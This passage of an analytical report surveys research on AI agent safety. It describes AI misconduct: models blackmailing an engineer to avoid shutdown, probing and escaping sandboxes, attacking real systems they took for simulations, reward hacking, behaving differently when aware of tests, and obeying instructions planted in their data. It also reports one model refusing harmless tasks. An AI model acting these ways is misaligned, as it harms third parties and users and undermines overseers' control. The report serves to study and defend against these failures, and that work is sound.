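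The same study added software that enforced rules while the agent ran. The software reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden actions. Counting only successful leaks would have made the models themselves seem safer, when the improvement came entirely from the software around them.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use across 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst case, a model made unsafe tool calls for 66 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. The study also examined the internal signal that accompanies a refusal, using five models. In four of them, the signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weak signal made an unsafe call more likely.

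Lost refusals explain only part of the unsafe behaviour, however. When the researchers artificially restored the signal, most of the unsafe calls remained in four of the five models. When an unsafe call did go away, the model usually made no call at all and rarely made a safe one. Having tools available seems to introduce some unsafe behaviour of its own.

These experiments suggest that a model's record of safe conversation can make an agent built on it look much safer than it is. That record is some evidence about the model, but the results count against a common defence of the tool-only view, that years of safe conversation are a reason to trust a model with a few tools.

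### Training that carries over to action

Developers noticed the same gap in their own models. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could achieve a goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something plainly wrong. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96 per cent of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

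They considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, other training might have produced it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They settled mainly on the last. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly talked to but not for agents. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of the training on a smaller model, bad behaviour in the dilemmas fell slightly and then levelled off early.

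Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misaligned actions, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 3% |
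| A larger set of those examples, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The advice row is the most surprising. Those conversations contained no tool use, and the user faced the dilemma, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations that closely resembled the tests. Training in conversation can therefore carry over to action. The earlier chat training did not carry over, and the main difference was in what it taught. Removing the final rewrite, which brought each answer closer to Anthropic's published principles for Claude, undid most of the benefit.

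Training on documents about those principles, together with stories of AIs behaving well, also cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in a separate experiment. Anthropic also added descriptions of tools to its existing chat exercises, although the tools were of no use for the requests. The model then improved on the dilemmas faster, by a small but significant margin. Including tools in safety training seems to have made the training carry over better to situations where tools were present.

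Training a model on close copies of a test can hide the symptom that the test is supposed to detect. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar scenarios, so its score is less informative than those of the later models.

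Even those scores cover only a few kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic used the new methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and warn that the methods may not prevent reward hacking. Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company when an exercise left it a way to do so. Its temptation differed from those in the tests, because it had a task it could not finish and nobody was threatening to shut it down.

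### What forty safety tests measure

If conversation is a poor guide to action, tests of agents need to let them act, and most now do. Li and colleagues examined 40 benchmarks for agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only one, a set of text adventure games from 2023, was limited to text. Another 26 gave the agent a fixed set of tools, seven gave it broad or extensible tools such as a command line, and six let it plan over many steps with a lasting memory.

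Li and colleagues argue that a model that is safe when it can only write may become unsafe once it has tools. Their comparison does not test this, because the benchmarks also differ in tasks, models and scoring. *Mind the GAP* and *Behavior Beyond Text* are better evidence for the claim because they compared words and actions in the same models.

Li and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree about which models are safest. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks, all of which involved tools or a simulated workplace. GPT-5.4 carried out only 4 per cent of openly harmful requests in one benchmark, but in another it followed every malicious instruction hidden in its data. Grok 4.20 carried out 74 per cent of the harmful requests but followed only 40 per cent of the hidden instructions, the lowest share of any model. Agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0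 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), no better than chance.

Ten of the 12 models scored zero on one benchmark, so its ranking could hardly have matched the others. But the reversals among the other benchmarks are too large to come from that alone. Refusing a harmful request from a user and ignoring a planted instruction in an email are different skills, so a single safety score for a model means little.

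Most of these benchmarks also measure safety at only one point in time, and none systematically measures how it changes over extended use. They would therefore miss in-context reward hacking that takes many rounds to develop. Li and colleagues point out another slow failure that no benchmark covers. When a harness condenses a long history, it can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent carries on without it. They cite real incidents in which this led to destructive actions. Condensing the history was one of the two settings that improved GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, so a change that makes an agent more capable can also remove one of its safeguards.

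The settings are mostly artificial. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified sandboxes, four give agents real software in isolated containers, one has a language model simulate the tools, and one uses live systems. In one container-based benchmark, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 per cent of risky tasks even though the user's request was harmless. A benchmark with simulated tools reported failures in 23.9 per cent of cases. The tasks and models differed, so realism may not explain the gap, but Li and colleagues suspect that agents look safer in simple settings because they cannot work out how to do damage there.

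Artificial settings can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude may have treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. But a model that treats a scenario as fiction may still do harm outside it, as when Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it took for simulated ones. Comparing the results of these benchmarks with records of real incidents would help to show which tests predict behaviour outside the laboratory, but nobody has done this yet.

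## Experiments that change the model or narrow its permissions

Anthropic has taken a step towards such a comparison by testing several models in three simulated scenarios based on its own incidents, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These tests keep the setting the same and change the model, the reverse of the experiments above.

### Eight models in one setting

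The main scenario recreates the exercise in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model has to find a flag, but the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Another language model, the auditor, builds the simulated internet around the model and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. It reports 150 runs, apparently for each model. In another scenario, the models worked on ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox.

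| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These results help separate capability from propensity. Opus 5 did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, but Anthropic also found it "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting software flaws, so lower capability may explain part of the gap. Lower capability cannot explain the result for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic calls it the most capable model in the set. A newer and stronger model can therefore be safer in the same setting. The table doesn't show steady progress, though, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are older than Mythos 5.1 and did severe harm less often in the hacking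 exercise.

A third scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the software flaws easy to exploit so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill. None of the eight models attacked the simulated company. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack, and this version attacked the company in 38 per cent of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, so the extra training accounts for the difference.

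Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further with more exercises that reward a model for accepting a real obstacle. An automated grader scored biased reasoning in 12 scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The copy's average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

A model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the newer Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests.

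### Doubts about the simulated rates

In every run with severe harm, the model had concluded that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 drew such conclusions less often and, when they did, were less likely to do severe harm.

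The models were right, since the exercise was a simulation, so Anthropic is unsure how well the results predict real conduct. If a message from a supposed software maintainer reads as though a language model wrote it, a model can reasonably infer that nobody will get hurt. The auditor also pushes models towards misconduct, which probably raises the rates of misconduct, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear authority come up in ordinary use. It trusts the broad differences between models more than their exact ranking.

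The only comparable figure from a real network comes from AISI's test, where Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 21 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent in the simulation. The tasks and definitions differ, so the gap does not measure the simulation's error, but it is a reason not to treat 82 per cent as a forecast.

Results also vary between simulations. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, more often than a reader might expect from the table's zero for Mythos 5.1 alone. However, they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

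Awareness of being tested makes all of these measurements harder to interpret. Anthropic found signs that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake.

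### Rerunning the real transcripts with edited evidence

Anthropic's researchers also experimented with transcripts of the real incidents. They cut a transcript just before an important action, edited what the model had last read and let the model continue. When the rerun lasted more than one step, a Claude model simulated the computers' replies.

For Mythos 5, researchers chose one moment when the model was still exploring and another when it was about to commit to publishing its package. They inserted details, such as security certificates, that pointed either to the real internet or to a simulation. At the later moment, details pointing to the real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns, whichever evidence it had read. At the earlier moment,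 that rate stayed between 74 and 89 per cent.

The upload stopped only when a line of output unambiguously described the target as a live host on the public internet, not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original plan, but in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, so more proof of reality made little difference. Signs that it lacked permission made a large one:

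| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still engaged the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The detailed percentages match whole numbers out of 48, so each row probably represents about 48 reruns. That is enough reruns to be confident about a fall from 69 to 23 per cent, but not about the difference between 69 and 67 per cent.

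The two models had done similar things for different reasons, so the same correction would not have worked on both. Opus 4.7 needed to be told that it had no permission, while Mythos 5 needed a statement too plain to explain away.

The timing of the reminder also mattered. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. An instruction can lose much of its effect within a few steps, which is a serious weakness in a job that takes hundreds of steps.

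An extra option made the internal research model safer in one experiment. Anthropic added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised the model no penalty for using it. When Anthropic reran the task from the moment the model found its target machine gone, the model gave up within four turns every time.

Anthropic then gave the same transcripts to other models and recorded their next step. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, that model held back in about 23 per cent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent and Opus 5 in all of them. At the point where the internal research model turned on its target's neighbours, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75 per cent of the time and Opus 5 almost never. Each rerun put a model in the middle of another model's reasoning for a single turn, so the results don't reliably show what the model would do if it worked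 on the task from the start. Still, Opus 5's results show that holding back every time in one situation can be weak evidence that a model will hold back in another.

### Models from other developers

All of that evidence comes from one company testing its own models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, compared five models from three developers on the same office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with the same tools. An attacker had planted instructions in the text that the agents read. Each model faced 949 attempts:

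| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

The comparison agrees with Anthropic's on the main point. Models with the same access differed greatly in the harm they did, and the two strongest did the least. Flash Lite's low figure probably reflects weakness, since an agent that fails most of its own tasks will also fail most of an attacker's. Weakness can't explain GPT-5.5's result, because it completed more ordinary tasks than any other model and none of the planted ones. That zero applies only to this fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large earlier test.

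*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model made much less difference. The paper tested attacks on personal agents running on the open model Qwen 3.5, then repeated the scenarios for one agent, IronClaw, with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Some attacks needed rewording, and one failed with GPT-5.5, but most still worked. Many of the requests resembled ordinary work, such as reading a file or sending a message, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described for phishing emails. Making a model less inclined to do harm helps when the model has some sign that an action is wrong.

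### How ordinary software enforces a permission

An operating system protects its files from a user who types a dangerous command, whether that user is malicious, mistaken or deceived. Pirch and colleagues want harnesses to treat a language model in the same way. A sentence in the prompt cannot do this, so enforcement needs separate code between the model's request and the tool:

```
request = the tool and details that the model wrote
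if the tool is not on the declared list: refuse
if the details go beyond what the user approved: refuse
otherwise: run the tool
return the result, or the refusal, as text
```

The model's reasons appear nowhere in this check. A model that is confused, deceived or determined to finish its task gets the same answer.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind for MCP servers, small programs that give agents access to files, websites and other services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. These servers often run with all of the user's privileges. Under AgentBound, each server comes with a manifest listing the general kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user makes these specific, for example by choosing a folder or a web address. The server then runs inside a container,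 an isolated environment that starts with no access and gains only what both the manifest and the user allow.

Suppose an agent writes documentation for a program. It uses one server that can only read the code and write a single file, and another that can only visit one website. An attacker plants an instruction to erase the code and send copies elsewhere. Even if the model obeys, both actions fail because the code folder is read-only and the firewall blocks the unknown address.

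### What AgentBound stopped and missed

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on a server they had written to steal a private login key. Without AgentBound, the server stole the key. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it, and when AgentBound also restricted file access, the server could not read the key. They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their count, AgentBound prevented nine attacks, including every one that tried to use files, commands or network addresses beyond the server's permissions.

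The attacks that got through stayed within the permissions or did not involve the computer's resources. In one, the agent used a permitted service to send a cryptocurrency payment to the wrong recipient. Permission to use a payment service does not specify which payments the owner wants. In another attack, a server misused its legitimate access to a database.

The slowdown was small. Starting a server took up to about 400 milliseconds longer, and each later operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary jobs fail because a permission is missing, which may matter more to users than the delay.

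That depends on the accuracy of the manifests. A language model drafted them for 296 popular servers, and the researchers asked the developers of 96 to check them. About three-quarters of those developers never replied, so the reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is less reliable than it sounds. It matches 17 acceptances out of 21 clear verdicts. A separate manual check of 48 servers agreed with 96.5 per cent of the individual entries. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would break a feature, whereas an unnecessary permission would allow access the server doesn't need.

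The results of the security tests also depend on the user making sensible choices, because a member of the research team gave the consent. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of approval requests and grant too much. Testers hired by Anthropic approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that this risk is real.

### Partial enforcement

A barrier that blocks only some routes of attack can look much stronger than it is. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four personal agents, mostly with the recommended settings. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and 11 worked on NemoClaw, a wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Seven worked on IronClaw, which its developers built for security, and seven on Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. A few attacks did not apply to every agent, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

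Sandboxing worked well where the developers had applied it fully. Nanobot resisted all five attacks on its sandbox, while IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one through because of small mistakes. None of the four agents stopped one user from obtaining another user's data or blocked unauthorised messages to outsiders. OpenClaw had a published threat model and some rules of its own, but its code provided less protection than its documentation described.

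### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A list of permissions doesn't work well for an agent that needs to read strangers' emails and also send its own. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this by controlling how text can influence actions. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model reads only this request and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the company's accounts to a stranger, the planning model never reads it, and the program has no step that would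 carry it out.

The notes can still affect the contents of the summary. CaMeL therefore lets developers add rules about information, for example that private data may go only to people entitled to read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter checks these rules at each tool call because some relevant facts, such as the recipient, may not be known earlier.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without such extra rules, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction. When the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

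CaMeL's drawback was much larger than AgentBound's delay. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. A planner that must write its program before seeing any data cannot easily adjust to unexpected data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a harsher trade-off. When CaMeL was rerun without the extra rules, it let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category. With the rules on, it blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. The contrast with the 0.2 per cent above suggests that results depend heavily on which attacks a benchmark includes. Another design in the same comparison, Randori, combined near-perfect security with normal usefulness, so security may not require a large loss of usefulness.

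No design of this type can determine what the user meant. If someone tells an agent to do whatever a document says, the document's instructions become part of the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a limit of all defences that track information flow.

### When the lost tasks are worth it

Let *q* be the share of jobs that contain a planted attack, and *L* the damage from a successful attack, measured in completed jobs. A defence pays for itself when:

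*q* × (fall in attack success) × *L* > (fall in task success)

For CaMeL's averages over the five models, *q* × *L* must exceed 0.216 / 0.127, or about 1.7. If one job in a thousand contains an attack, a successful attack must do more damage than 1,700 completed jobs are worth. For the two strongest models, which already resisted nearly all the attacks, the threshold rises to about 18,000 jobs.

These figures are rough, because the attacks and the lost tasks come from different benchmarks, and real attackers would adapt. They do show that as models get better at resisting attacks, a restriction prevents fewer successful attacks but still causes much of the same loss in completed tasks. On this basis, CaMeL would rarely be worth using for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it might be for one that controls a hospital's records, where a single successful attack could be disastrous.

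Many agents probably have tools they could lose without a noticeable effect on their work. Babu (2026), in *AgentBetta*, tested an agent that starts each task with little access and gains more only when a check shows a need for it. On one benchmark the agent completed 91.38 per cent of tasks, while the typical number of available tools fell from five to zero. When Babu removed one more element from configurations that had worked, the task still succeeded in 56 per cent of trials and failed or could not be verified in the rest. The results varied between benchmarks and model families, and the study measured completed tasks, not harm.

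### Weighing the model against the barrier

A barrier that works can reduce harm far more than the differences between current models do. Take the simulated rates of severe harm, 82 per cent for Mythos 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and suppose that a barrier fails in one run out of 100:

| | No barrier | Barrier that fails in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 0.82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.33% |

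In this example, the barrier divides the risk by 100 and the better model divides it by about 2.5. The company can get the larger benefit without understanding the model's reasoning, but it has to know that the barrier works. The 1 per cent figure is invented. Anthropic's incidents had no isolation, so the "no barrier" column applied.

Propensity matters most in that column, where nobody foresaw the gap or somebody made a mistake. It is also the harder of the two to verify. Engineers can test a firewall rule by trying to connect, but Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not warn of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. The rate of about 30 per cent in the newer models is a clear improvement, but it is still far too high to rely on those models without a barrier.

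The model also affects how often a barrier is tested. In a small number of reruns with Claude Code's auto mode, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. A fixed rule that covers the action blocks every attempt, but auto mode relies on a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes, so repeated attempts make it more likely that one gets through. Auto mode asks the user what to do after three consecutive blocks, which limits the number of attempts as long as the user pays attention.

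Some simple measures combine the two approaches. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple changes at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96 per cent. These descriptions work only if the model follows them, so they can only supplement an enforced limit. A cautious model can also block harmless work, and the user loses as much as if a permission had blocked it. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, perhaps because the setting resembled an attack.
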